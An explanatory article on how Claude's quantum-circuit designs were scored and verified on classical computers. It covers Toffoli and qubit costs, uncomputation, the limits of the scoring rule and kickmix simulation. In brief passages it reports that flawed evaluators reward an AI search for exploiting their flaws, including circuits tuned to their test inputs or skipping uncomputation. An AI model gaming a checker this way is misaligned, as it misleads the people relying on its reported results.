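# How the gains in Claude's quantum circuits were measured without quantum hardware

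## What did the study do, and what is a quantum circuit?

A quantum circuit is a fixed list of operations that a quantum computer carries out on its qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits that Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's language models, designed for eight tasks. Four researchers from Harvard University, the AI company Anthropic and the quantum-computing company QuEra published it as a preprint in October 2026. For seven of the tasks, the paper reports designs that use both fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best earlier ones. A Toffoli gate flips a target bit only if two control bits are both 1, and it is one of the resource-intensive operations on the machines engineers hope to build. For the eighth task, the model found a new architecture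 for modular inversion, an arithmetic step in quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography.

All of these results are resource estimates. The team used each circuit to calculate what the quantum computation would need, without running the circuit on quantum hardware. The gains are differences between counts, and their meaning depends on what the team counted, how it checked that the circuits work, and which earlier designs it compared them with.

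### Qubits, gates and circuits

A bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can also be in a superposition, which is a weighted combination of the two. A register of n qubits can be in a superposition of all 2ⁿ bit strings. Reading the register gives only one of those strings, at random, with probabilities that the weights determine, so a quantum computer cannot try every input and print all the answers. Quantum algorithms get their advantage from interference. Each term in a superposition has a phase, which is a sign or, more generally, a complex factor. A well-designed algorithm arranges the phases so that terms leading to wrong answers cancel and terms leading to right ones add up.

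A gate is a single operation on one or a few qubits. The X gate flips a qubit from 0 to 1 or back. The CNOT gate flips a target qubit if a control qubit is 1, and the Toffoli gate flips its target if two control qubits are both 1. When the register is in a superposition, each of these gates acts on every term. A circuit is the list of gates in the order they act, not physical wiring. For large circuits, designers write an ordinary program that generates this list.

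Existing quantum computers have hundreds to thousands of qubits, too few for many of the algorithms that promise an advantage over classical machines, according to Anthropic's own account of the work, *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026). These are physical qubits, made from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light, and each is noisy. Error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit over many physical qubits so that the machine can detect and repair faults during a computation. Gu and colleagues count logical qubits, which hardware has only begun to provide. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) describes experiments by Quantinuum and JPMorganChase in which the largest trial of an optimization algorithm used 12 logical qubits and 97 physical ones. The experimenters did not establish fault tolerance for the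 full computation.

### Why a circuit cannot branch or forget

Each of the eight tasks is a subroutine that evaluates an ordinary function, the kind a laptop can compute for any single input. The subroutine is part of a larger quantum algorithm that needs the function evaluated on a superposition of inputs. Gu and colleagues stress two constraints this imposes that ordinary programs do not face.

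An ordinary program branches by reading a value and jumping to the line of code that value selects. If the value is in superposition, there is no single line to jump to. The gate list must therefore contain the gates for every branch, with controls that make each gate act only on the terms of the superposition that belong to its branch, and the circuit executes all of these gates on every run.

Take two input qubits, a and b, and an answer qubit r that starts at 0. If a is 1, the answer is b; if a is 0, the answer is the opposite of b. A conventional processor checks a and executes only the case that applies. A circuit that translates this rule literally uses a Toffoli gate controlled by a and b for the first case. For the second, it flips a and b, applies another Toffoli gate, and flips them back. The circuit includes both Toffoli gates whatever the input is.

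There is a cheaper way, because the rule is a roundabout test of whether a and b are equal. Add an ancilla, a scratch qubit s that starts at 0. One CNOT from a to s and another from b to s leave s at 0 if the inputs agree and at 1 if they differ. A CNOT from s to r, followed by an X gate on r, then sets r to 1 exactly when a and b agree. This circuit has no Toffoli gates at all, and it got there by changing the method instead of tidying up the first version. (For a function this small a designer could also write straight into r and skip the ancilla. Larger functions rarely allow that.)

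At this point, s still holds an intermediate result. An ordinary program would overwrite it, but quantum gates are reversible, so they cannot simply erase a value. The circuit has to uncompute it by applying the two CNOT gates to s again, which returns s to 0.

| a | b | s after the comparison | r | s after uncomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
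| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Uncomputation Using Qubricks*, a tutorial from another quantum-computing company, PsiQuantum, works through the same comparison on longer strings. To test whether a string is symmetric, the circuit compares each bit with the bit in the mirrored position and records the result. It then has to undo the comparisons, because the next test needs the original bits.

The column for r is correct whether or not the circuit cleans up s, so a test that looked only at answers would miss a dirty ancilla. The damage appears later, when the algorithm relies on interference. Suppose b is 0 and a is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and suppose the algorithm has already used r and cleared it. It now applies a Hadamard gate to a. This gate turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, where |0⟩ and |1⟩ are the usual notation for a qubit in state 0 or 1. If s is clean,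 the result is

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 → |0⟩

because the two contributions to |1⟩ have opposite signs and cancel. The algorithm reads 0 with certainty. If s still holds the comparison, which for b = 0 is a copy of a, the state has two entries per term, a and then s:

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2 → (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ − |1⟩|1⟩)/2

The terms don't cancel, because the leftover value in s makes them different. Measuring qubit a now gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the result no longer reveals what the algorithm was built to find. Physicists say that a and s are entangled.

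An intermediate value occupies qubits until the circuit uncomputes it, and uncomputing it takes more gates. A Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, compares these values to rough work on an exam, where keeping the sheets takes up room and clearing them takes extra steps. An episode in Crichigno and Flammia (2026), *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, shows how much uncomputing can add to a circuit's gate cost. Their first draft of a checking program for a different circuit-design problem failed to test part of the circuit's action, so a circuit that skipped its uncomputation would have passed at half the cost. They caught the defect before any scoring began.

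A circuit can uncompute some ancillas without running the gates backwards. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut for an ancilla that holds the AND of two other qubits, a value that takes a Toffoli gate to compute. The circuit applies a Hadamard gate to the ancilla, measures it and resets it to 0. The measurement outcome is random. If it is 0, nothing more is needed. If it is 1, every term in which the AND was 1 has picked up a minus sign, and the circuit removes those minus signs with a two-qubit gate that takes few resources. This saves the second Toffoli gate, but a circuit that omits the correction leaves wrong phases behind, which, like a dirty ancilla, don't show up in the answer.

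When a task tolerates rare errors, a design can also save resources by leaving out parts that only unusual inputs would need. Gu and colleagues allowed this in some of their circuits.

### How the search worked

Researchers used to explore these trade-offs by hand, and Khattar and colleagues at Google Quantum AI write that a single subroutine often took months. Automatic optimizers existed, but they typically applied rewriting rules already known to preserve what a circuit computes, because other changes were hard to test. This confined them to variations on a given design. Checking an arbitrary new circuit directly can require a large working quantum computer or a simulation that needs exponentially more computation as the circuit grows. Gu and colleagues worked with a restricted kind of circuit that an ordinary computer can check quickly, so they could accept designs of any shape.

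Andi Gu of Harvard led the project as a member of Anthropic's STEM Fellows Program, with Alek Kemeny, a quantum physicist at Anthropic, as mentor. The other two authors are Susanne Yelin of Harvard and Mikhail Lukin of Harvard and QuEra. The preprint is dated 15 October 2026, and Anthropic published its account the next day. Anthropic therefore helped measure its own model. The team partly offset this by releasing the task descriptions, circuits and testing programs, which let outsiders rerun the checks without access to Claude.

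For each task, the researchers gave Claude a specification in plain language, and Claude wrote a Python program that generates a circuit. The evaluator, a separate classical program, ran Claude's program, checked the circuit and returned either a list of errors or a score. The score was the Toffoli count multiplied by the peak number of qubits in use. Claude then revised the design and submitted it again. The preprint calls the framework evolutionary because the search followed several approaches at once and kept promising candidates as material for later rounds. *Toward Quantum Software Automation* (2026) describes a similar project, in which the prompt includes the output of the last program the evaluator ran and the formula for the score that ranks the candidates.

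The general method was not new. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design*, relate it to AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. It also had a direct precedent in quantum computing. After a March 2026 paper estimated the resources needed to break a widely used elliptic curve, a public contest called ecdsa.fail invited improvements to one of the circuits required. Khattar and colleagues report that more than a hundred people took part, most of them without a background in quantum computing, and used AI coding agents to cut the circuit's Toffoli count roughly in half.

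Anthropic describes Claude as "working largely on its own". The search on the elliptic-curve task ran for a reported 53 hours. According to *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, nobody intervened during the ordinary rounds, though the researchers set the initial conditions and sometimes asked the model to widen its search. Claude had a good deal of autonomy, but people chose the tasks, supplied the evaluator and decided what the score would reward. A different score could have favoured different circuits.

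A circuit's quality is easier to establish than the model's share of the credit, because the Toffoli count is the same whoever designed the circuit. Sharma and Lau divided the work in the same way for circuits that price financial contracts, with Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon as the agents. Because some of their runs had human help and their circuits share ancestry, they make no claim about how reliable the process is and call for repeated comparisons under equal budgets.

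Correctness depends almost entirely on the evaluator. Crichigno and Flammia point out that a flawed evaluator rewards a search for exploiting its flaws, and that this has already happened with approximate circuits tuned to the inputs used to test them.

### The eight tasks

The tasks come from numerical computation, chemistry, optimization, quantum simulation and number theory. To motivate them, Gu and colleagues list several kinds of subroutine that recur across quantum algorithms: decoders, numerical functions, modular arithmetic, and lookup tables that load ordinary data into quantum registers. These subroutines often account for most of the resources an algorithm uses. Khattar and colleagues give two examples from their own benchmarks. Computing 1/√x is the bottleneck in certain simulations of electrically charged particles, including some relevant to fusion reactors, and lookup tables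 are a bottleneck in the most efficient algorithms for chemistry.

Three of the eight tasks give a good picture of what Claude had to build.

HHL (Harrow-Hassidim-Lloyd) is a quantum algorithm for solving systems of linear equations. At one step it must rotate a qubit by an angle that depends on a number held in another register, and the HHL angle circuit computes that angle. In November, Sharma and Lau beat the October preprint's record with a circuit for the same task. Their circuit uses two fewer qubits, and its Toffoli gate count multiplied by its qubit count is 28 percent lower.

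Reed–Solomon codes add redundant symbols to a message so that a receiver can find and correct errors, and a decoder uses the failed checks to work out which symbols are wrong. A quantum optimization algorithm called decoded quantum interferometry uses such a decoder as a subroutine to search for a polynomial that satisfies as many of a given set of conditions as possible. The earlier circuit used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which is a poor fit for a circuit that cannot branch because its sequence of steps depends on the input. According to Antipov, Claude switched to the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, which repeats similar steps a fixed number of times and so suits a fixed list of gates much better. Both are established classical methods, and the gain came from choosing the one that fits the constraint.

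An elliptic curve is a set of points, and **elliptic-curve point addition** combines two of them to get a third. Some of today's cryptography relies on the difficulty of working backwards from the result of many such additions, which a large quantum computer could do by running point addition as a subroutine. The study's circuit works with 256-bit numbers. Most of its resources go to modular inversion, which means finding a reciprocal in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number. For example, the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

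Classical computers can invert with a method called divsteps, which Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published in 2019. It runs in many small rounds, each of which takes one of several branches. A reversible circuit must be able to retrace those choices, and storing them all takes so many qubits that divsteps had been impractical for this purpose. Claude's circuit works out some of the past choices from the numbers still in its registers. The first rules Claude tried for doing this held only for small examples. It then derived algebraic relations that give a general formula, tested the formula numerically and proved it in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Recovering a choice takes gates, so the circuit recovers the branches that need few gates to infer and stores a record of the others. Changing which branches are stored gives a family of circuits, some with fewer qubits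 and others with fewer gates.

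## What do Toffoli and qubit counts measure?

The divsteps circuits come in versions with fewer qubits and versions with fewer gates. To choose between them, a search needs a rule for how much each resource counts. Gu and colleagues' score counts Toffoli gates and qubits and ignores every other operation. That choice is based on how engineers expect error-corrected quantum computers to work, and it suits some machines better than others.

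### Why Toffoli gates are expensive

The table gives a Toffoli gate's effect on its target t for every setting of the controls a and b, which keep their values.

| a | b | t before | t after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a Toffoli gate's target bit starts at 0, it ends up holding a AND b, where a and b are the control bits. X and CNOT gates can only flip bits and add them modulo 2, so computing a product of two bits, a carry or a choice between two values requires a Toffoli gate or an equivalent. For arithmetic, the Toffoli count is therefore close to the number of AND operations in the chosen method.

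X, CNOT and Hadamard gates belong to a family called the Clifford gates. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that contains only Clifford gates and starts from plain 0s, so a quantum computer needs at least one other kind of gate to do anything a laptop can't. The usual choices are the Toffoli gate and the T gate, which leaves |0⟩ unchanged and multiplies |1⟩ by the phase e^(iπ/4).

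T and Toffoli gates take more resources than Clifford gates because of error correction. The surface code, the most studied error-correcting code, stores a logical qubit in a square patch of physical qubits and repeatedly measures them to detect errors. The machine can apply Clifford gates directly to these patches while keeping errors contained, but it has no equally simple method for T and Toffoli gates. For those, it prepares extra qubits in a particular state, called a magic state, then uses Clifford gates and measurements to transfer the gate's effect to the data. This uses up the magic state, so each T or Toffoli gate needs a new one.

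Newly prepared magic states are usually too noisy for a long computation. A standard remedy is distillation, which turns several noisy states into fewer, cleaner ones and discards batches that fail a check. A factory is the part of the machine that does this. Gidney and Fowler, in *Efficient magic state factories with a catalyzed |CCZ⟩ to 2|T⟩ transformation*, describe a factory for CCZ states, each of which supplies one Toffoli gate. Their factory measures 12d by 6d, where d is the code distance, a measure of how many physical faults the code can withstand. Since a surface-code patch is about d by d, the factory takes up about as much room as 72 logical qubits. It produces one CCZ state every 5.5d rounds of error checking.

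Those states are still imperfect. With physical gates that fail once in a thousand operations, Gidney and Fowler expect about one faulty state in 10 billion. For more demanding algorithms, enlarging the factory by about 20 percent can reduce this to about one in a trillion. A circuit with fewer Toffoli gates needs fewer magic states, so it can also tolerate slightly worse ones.

Some researchers count T gates instead. The textbook circuit for a Toffoli gate uses seven of them. Gidney's *Halving the cost of quantum addition* (2018) describes a method, equivalent to an earlier one by Cody Jones, that uses four T gates to write the AND of two qubits into an ancilla. Four T gates per Toffoli is now the common conversion, so a circuit with 1,000 Toffolis and no other gates that need magic states has a T count of about 4,000. But the conversion rate depends on how the hardware makes its magic states.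 Gidney and Fowler's second factory turns each CCZ state into two T states, so on a machine that uses it, a Toffoli gate takes about the same resources as two T gates.

### Why the qubit count is a peak

The qubit count is the largest number of logical qubits in use at any one time, because a machine needs at least that many to run the circuit. It includes the inputs, the answer and every ancilla that the circuit has not yet returned to 0. The circuit can reuse an ancilla after returning it to 0, so ten temporary values needed one after another may take up only one qubit.

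A circuit that checks whether five input bits a, b, c, d and e are all 1 can compute ab, then abc, then abcd, using one Toffoli gate and one ancilla for each. A fourth Toffoli gate writes abcde into the answer qubit, and three more clear the ancillas in reverse order. This version uses seven Toffoli gates and nine qubits: five inputs, one answer and three ancillas.

The circuit can manage with two ancillas if it clears ab early and reuses the space:

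| Toffoli gate | First ancilla afterwards | Second ancilla afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute ab | ab | 0 |
| 2. Compute abc | ab | abc |
| 3. Clear ab | 0 | abc |
| 4. Compute abcd | abcd | abc |
| 5. Write abcde to the answer | abcd | abc |
| 6. Clear abcd | 0 | abc |
| 7. Compute ab again | ab | abc |
| 8. Clear abc | ab | 0 |
| 9. Clear ab | 0 | 0 |

The peak falls to eight qubits and the Toffoli count rises to nine. Clearing a value early takes no extra gates if the circuit has finished with it, but here the circuit needs ab again to clear abc. The search multiplies the Toffoli count by the peak qubit count, and a lower score is better. The second version scores worse, at 9 × 8 = 72 against 7 × 9 = 63 for the first, because the two extra Toffoli gates raise the score more than the saved qubit lowers it.

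### Two ways to add

Addition is a more realistic case, since nearly all quantum arithmetic depends on it. To add two n-bit numbers, a circuit works through the columns from right to left, as on paper. Each column has two input bits and a carry coming in, and its carry out is 1 if at least two of those three bits are 1. Computing each carry takes one Toffoli gate and a few CNOT gates, so computing all the carries takes about n Toffoli gates. The circuit then has to clear the carries.

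An adder that Steven Cuccaro and colleagues published in 2004 writes each carry over one of the input bits, so it needs hardly any ancillas and the addition fits in about 2n qubits. The circuit must then restore the overwritten bits by applying the Toffoli gates again in reverse, which brings the total to about 2n Toffoli gates.

Gidney puts each carry in its own ancilla. The input is still stored in other qubits, so the circuit can clear the carry by measurement, which takes no T gates. This reduces the T count of an n-bit adder from about 8n to about 4n, or from 2n Toffoli gates to n. The circuit needs about n extra ancillas, for a peak of about 3n qubits.

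For 256-bit numbers, ignoring the odd gate or qubit at the ends, the two designs compare as follows:

| | Cuccaro adder | Gidney adder |
|---|---|---|
| Toffoli gates | 512 | 256 |
| Qubits at peak | 512 | 768 |
| Combined cost | 262,144 | 196,608 |

Gidney's adder halves the gate count, but it lowers the combined cost by only 25 percent.

Suppose the adder is part of a larger algorithm in which 1,000 other qubits hold data during the addition. The peaks become 1,512 and 1,768 qubits, and the product of Toffoli count and peak qubits for this step is now 42 percent lower for Gidney's version, because the extra ancillas are a smaller share of the total. If another step of the algorithm already needs 2,000 qubits, Gidney's version saves gates without raising the algorithm's peak qubit count.

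Using an adder with fewer Toffoli gates can also raise the cost of the whole algorithm. For example, an algorithm might have 100,000 Toffoli gates and reach its peak of 1,512 qubits during a single addition. Replacing that adder with Gidney's removes 256 gates, about a quarter of a percent, but raises the peak to 1,768 qubits, so the algorithm's combined cost rises by about 17 percent. The Claude search scored each subroutine separately, so the circuit with the best score is not necessarily the best one for a given algorithm.

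### Why multiply the two counts?

An automated search has to rank its candidates, and the simplest way is to use a single number, in this case the product of the Toffoli and qubit counts. If a machine performs Toffoli gates one after another at a steady rate, its running time is proportional to the Toffoli count, so the product is proportional to the number of qubits multiplied by how long they are in use. Every logical qubit also has a small chance of failing in each round of error correction, even when no gate acts on it, so the risk of failure grows with roughly the same product.

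Other groups score circuits this way too. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, use the number of qubits times the number of T gates, which they call the spacetime cost. At Google, they set teams of Gemini 4 agents to design quantum programs along with formal proofs that the programs work. (A cost in T gates is about four times the same circuit's cost in Toffoli gates, so figures from the two projects need converting before anyone compares them.)

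One of their results is for a program that simulates how an energetic helium nucleus slows down in fusion fuel. Its spacetime cost is 11.8 times lower than the baseline's, which is the product of two reductions. The logical qubit count fell by a factor of 1.3, from 5,650 to 4,338, and the number of T gates fell by a factor of about 9. The new circuit uses fewer T gates because it repeats its main step 12.8 times less often, although each repetition uses 1.42 times as many. The qubit reduction contributes little to the factor of 11.8, but it would matter most to someone with a machine of 5,000 logical qubits, because only the new version fits on it.

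Multiplying the counts gives proportional changes in each the same weight, so a design with half the gates can use twice the qubits and get the same score. The effect of removing one qubit therefore depends on the circuit. In the 256-bit Cuccaro adder, it lowers the score about as much as removing one Toffoli gate. In Shirobokov and colleagues' arcsine circuit, which has 3,698 T gates and 100 qubits, it lowers the score about as much as removing 37 T gates.

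This rate is reasonable for someone with a large machine and many runs to complete, such as the 500 that the fusion calculation needs. If one circuit takes half as long as another but needs twice the qubits, the operator can run two copies of the smaller circuit side by side and finish all the runs in the same time.

The rate does not hold on a small computer. A computer with 600 logical qubits can run the Cuccaro adder but not Gidney's, whatever their scores. On a computer with thousands of unused qubits, the extra ancillas are no drawback, and Gidney's adder has the full benefit of using half as many gates.

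Using the peak also overstates how many qubits some circuits typically occupy. Gidney's adder fills its 256 carry ancillas one at a time as it moves along the number, so on average only about half are in use while it performs its Toffoli gates. Adding up the qubits in use at each Toffoli gate gives about 164,000, instead of the 196,608 that the peak gives. The difference matters only if the rest of the algorithm can use the empty ancillas in the meantime.

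According to 林, the preprint notes that the appropriate score depends on the hardware and the application. For example, in a search problem where the machine looks up items in a list, Shirobokov and colleagues count rounds of lookups instead of qubits and T gates, because they assume the lookups take most of the time.

### What the score leaves out

**Circuit depth** is the number of layers in a circuit when gates that don't depend on each other run at the same time. Two circuits can each have 1,000 Toffoli gates, but one must run them in sequence while the other can run them in ten batches of 100. The second may finish far sooner if the machine can make 100 magic states at once. Both adders above are slow because each carry depends on the one before it. Designers have known since 2004 how to build adders whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n, but these use more gates and ancillas,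 so a search that minimizes the product would tend to reject them. Estimates for attacks on ciphers normally include depth. *Quantum Circuit Optimization with LLMs under a Structured Guideline* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists Toffoli depth alongside the qubit and Toffoli counts. The paper also notes that experts must redo the design for each optimization target, which implies that the best circuit depends on the score.

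The score doesn't count Clifford gates, and this can leave out a lot of work. For example, several quantum algorithms use lookup tables. Reading a table of 1,024 entries takes roughly 1,000 Toffoli gates to select the right entry, and writing the data takes a CNOT, which is a Clifford gate, for every 1 in the table. If the entries are 32 bits long and half the bits are 1, that is about 16,000 CNOTs. Surface-code machines can perform many of these at once, so they add less time than 16,000 sequential gates would, but they still add some.

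Gidney's adder replaces 256 Toffoli gates with 256 measurements, and a classical controller has to process each outcome. The exchange is clearly worthwhile on hardware with fast measurements, but some of the advantage disappears if reading a qubit takes much longer than a gate.

**Data movement.** In the circuit model, a gate can act on any two or three qubits. In many superconducting designs, a qubit can interact only with its neighbours, and the machine needs free space and extra operations to connect distant ones. Machines that use single atoms as qubits can move them, which takes time. Toffoli and qubit counts leave out this work, so keeping related values close together doesn't improve a design's score.

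The product of the Toffoli and qubit counts includes qubits that wait while Toffoli gates act on others, but not the time when the whole computation waits for a magic state or a measurement result. The length of those waits depends on the machine. For example, Gidney and Fowler estimated that their magic state factory could let algorithms dominated by Toffoli gates run five times as fast as with an earlier factory design, without changing their circuits or Toffoli counts.

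### Cheaper magic states

Counting only Toffoli gates made most sense when a magic state took far more resources than any Clifford operation, and that gap has narrowed. In 2024 Craig Gidney, Noah Shutty and Cody Jones proposed magic state cultivation, which prepares a T state in a small patch of code, checks it repeatedly while enlarging the patch, and starts over if a check fails. They estimated that a T gate could take about the same resources as a CNOT gate between surface-code qubits.

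Gu and Lukin, from the Claude project, also co-wrote *Magic Tricycles*, a 2026 paper on generating magic states efficiently with a different family of error-correcting codes. If such methods succeed, Toffoli gates, the main target for reduction in the Claude search, will need fewer resources.

Counting only Toffoli gates can rank designs in the wrong order. In a made-up example, circuit A has 100 Toffoli gates and 3,000 Clifford gates, and circuit B has 150 Toffoli gates and 500 Clifford gates. If a Toffoli gate uses 100 times the resources of a Clifford gate, A uses less in total, at 13,000 units against 15,500. If it uses only five times as much, B uses less, at 1,250 units against 3,500. The Toffoli count favours A in both cases, so a search that treats Clifford gates as free would not penalise designs like A.

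The Toffoli count still matters even though magic states now take fewer resources to produce. Cultivation as first proposed reached error rates of around two in a billion under the assumed noise. An algorithm with many billions of Toffoli gates needs better states than that, which may still require distillation. The count also reflects how much computation the algorithm requires. A tenfold difference in Toffoli gates between two circuits remains strong evidence about the resources they would need, but a 20 percent difference is weaker evidence than it would have been ten years ago.

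### Why researchers treat lower counts as progress

Researchers can't yet time the large algorithms that use these subroutines, but they can count gates and qubits exactly, and anyone with the circuit can repeat the count. The counts also show how far away an application is. Shirobokov and colleagues write that many of the most promising applications need thousands of logical qubits and between a billion and a quadrillion (10⁹ to 10¹⁵) logical operations, while early error-corrected processors should be able to run about a million. Better hardware can narrow that gap, and so can circuits that need fewer qubits and operations. Anthropic relies on this reasoning when it says that practical quantum computers could arrive sooner because of Claude's designs.

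The best-known example is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulfur and carbon atoms in the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Chemists want to understand how the enzyme does this at room temperature, since the industrial version of the reaction needs heat and high pressure. The electrons in FeMoco interact so strongly that its energy is hard to calculate accurately on ordinary computers, and it became a standard test for quantum algorithms.

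In 2017 researchers estimated that the calculation would need about 50 trillion Toffoli gates. The estimate has since fallen by a factor of roughly 150,000, to about 340 million. At an assumed rate of 100,000 Toffoli gates per second, the calculation would take about an hour instead of 16 years. The whole reduction came from more compact ways to represent the interactions between electrons and better methods for simulating them, not from hardware. Gu and colleagues similarly attribute recent savings in other subroutines to changing the arithmetic, the representation of the data and the reversible circuit together.

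The FeMoco figures also show the limits of a single count. The 2017 method used 111 logical qubits. By 2021, a method from Joonho Lee and colleagues needed only about 5 billion Toffoli gates for the same model of the molecule, but around 2,100 logical qubits. The Toffoli count had fallen by a factor of more than 9,000, while the product of the two counts had fallen by a factor of about 500. Chemists had meanwhile argued that the original model left out important parts of the electronic structure. Lee and colleagues estimated that the same algorithm would need about 32 billion Toffoli gates, six times as many, for a larger model that includes those parts.

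## How can an ordinary computer check these circuits?

A low Toffoli count matters only if the circuit computes the right function, and a search that rewards low counts also rewards circuits that skip necessary steps. Gu and colleagues could check their candidate circuits on an ordinary computer because they allowed only certain kinds of gates.

### Why full simulation is impossible

To describe a general state of n qubits, a computer has to store 2ⁿ complex numbers, one for each bit string. For 40 qubits that is about a trillion numbers, or roughly 18 terabytes at 16 bytes each. Khattar and colleagues put the practical limit for checking general circuits at about 40 qubits. One of the study's elliptic-curve circuits uses 935 qubits, which would require about 3 × 10²⁸¹ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

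Deciding whether an arbitrary circuit performs a given operation is QMA-complete, so researchers expect it to be too hard, in the worst case, even for a large quantum computer.

### One bit string in, one bit string out

X, CNOT and Toffoli gates turn one bit string into another. If a circuit made only of these gates starts with 1011, its state after every gate is still a single string, and an ordinary computer can follow it by storing one bit per qubit.

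Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, the March 2026 estimate that led to the ecdsa.fail contest, gave a larger family of such circuits the name kickmix. A kickmix circuit contains only reversible logic gates, gates that change phases, and measurements used for uncomputation. (The name joins "phase kickback", the unwanted signs that these measurements produce, to the mixing of classical states.) Khattar and colleagues, whose paper also comes from Google, give the complete instruction set:

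| Kind | Instructions | Effect on a definite bit string |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible logic | X, CNOT, Toffoli, SWAP | Changes the bits |
| Phase | Z, CZ, CCZ | Flips the sign if one, two or three chosen qubits are all 1 |
| Phase | NEG, Z_POW | NEG flips the sign outright; Z_POW multiplies by a chosen phase if a qubit is 1 |
| Measurement and reset | HMR, R | HMR clears an ancilla by measuring it; R resets a qubit that should already be 0 |
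| Ordinary bits | Set to 0, set to 1, invert | Changes classical bits, such as stored measurement outcomes |

A circuit can also make any instruction conditional on classical bits.

The Claude study's evaluator uses the same principle. According to 林's description of the public code, the evaluator tracks a set of bits and a plus or minus sign through each test run. Its instruction set may differ in detail from Google's. A sign is enough if every phase gate multiplies by −1, but Google's set also allows finer angles, so Google's simulator stores the phase as a 128-bit number.

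Neither X nor any other gate in the table turns one string into two. A Hadamard gate does, so it appears only inside HMR, the shortcut that clears an ancilla by measuring it right after the gate. The same method applies to any function f(x) of the other qubits, not only to AND. If the ancilla holds f(x), each term of the superposition has the form |x⟩|f(x)⟩, and the Hadamard gate turns it into

|x⟩ (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 if f(x) = 0, or |x⟩ (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 if f(x) = 1.

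The measurement then gives an outcome m, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability for every x, so it reveals nothing about x and the superposition remains. After the ancilla is reset to 0, the term is −|x⟩|0⟩ if m and f(x) are both 1, and |x⟩|0⟩ otherwise. Without the Hadamard gate, measuring the ancilla would have revealed f(x) and removed every term with the other value.

The simulator picks m at random. If m and the ancilla are both 1, it flips the stored sign. It then sets the ancilla to 0 and applies any corrections the circuit specifies for that outcome. The table below follows a small circuit on the input a = b = 1. The circuit computes a AND b in an ancilla s, copies the result to r and clears s.

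| Step | a, b, s, r | Sign if m = 0 | Sign if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 0, 0 | + | + |
| Toffoli from a and b to s | 1, 1, 1, 0 | + | + |
| CNOT from s to r | 1, 1, 1, 1 | + | + |
| HMR on s | 1, 1, 0, 1 | + | − |
| CZ on a and b, only if m = 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | + | + |

Without the CZ gate, about half the runs on this input would end with a minus sign. A single run could miss the mistake, so it helps to repeat the same input. For Google's benchmark on computing 1/√x, the checking program tries all 3,133,452 allowed inputs 64 times each, or about 200 million runs. If a missing correction affects a given input, the chance that all 64 runs miss it is 1 in 2⁶⁴.

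The work of simulating a circuit grows in proportion to its number of gates, because each gate changes at most a few stored values. For the 935-qubit circuit, the state of one run is 935 bits and a sign, or less than 120 bytes. Google's software processes 64 to 512 runs at once by packing their bits together. On a single processor core, it built an 86-million-gate circuit for decoded quantum interferometry in under 5 seconds and completed 102,400 test runs of the decoder in 150 seconds. That is fast enough for a search to check every candidate. Babbush and colleagues trace the simulation method to a 2019 post by Craig Gidney, so it predates this use of language models.

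### From single inputs to superpositions

These tests use one definite input at a time, while the surrounding algorithm will give the circuit a superposition. The tests still apply because quantum gates are linear: a gate acts on each term separately and leaves the weights as they were. A sequence of gates is therefore linear too. If a circuit takes |x⟩|0⟩ to |x⟩|f(x)⟩ for every bit string x, then for any two strings x and y and any weights α and β it must also take

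α|x⟩|0⟩ + β|y⟩|0⟩ → α|x⟩|f(x)⟩ + β|y⟩|f(y)⟩.

The same holds for any number of terms. Two qubits can be in infinitely many superpositions, but there are only four definite inputs, and a circuit that is correct on those four is correct on every superposition of them. This is also true when the input register is entangled with other parts of the machine, because the other qubits only add more labels to each term.

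A circuit's action can be written as a matrix with one column for each input string. Testing an input gives one column. In a general circuit, a column can have 2ⁿ non-zero entries, which is why simulation takes so much computation. In a kickmix circuit, once the measurement outcomes are fixed, each column has a single non-zero entry. Its position gives the output string and its value gives the phase.

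The argument fails if the tests ignore phases. A circuit that produces |x⟩|f(x)⟩ from one input and −|y⟩|f(y)⟩ from another gives the right answer both times, but it turns a plus sign between the two terms of a superposition into a minus sign. (A phase that is the same for every input has no effect.) On quantum hardware, running the circuit on definite inputs would never reveal this error, because the phase of a single term does not affect any readout. The simulator on an ordinary computer stores the phase as a number, so the same test can check it against the correct value.

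A circuit with HMR instructions does slightly different things depending on the measurement outcomes, so the linear argument applies separately to each possible sequence of outcomes. If every sequence leads to the correct state, the outcomes carry no information about the input and the algorithm can ignore them. With a thousand measurements there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, so the simulator samples them at random.

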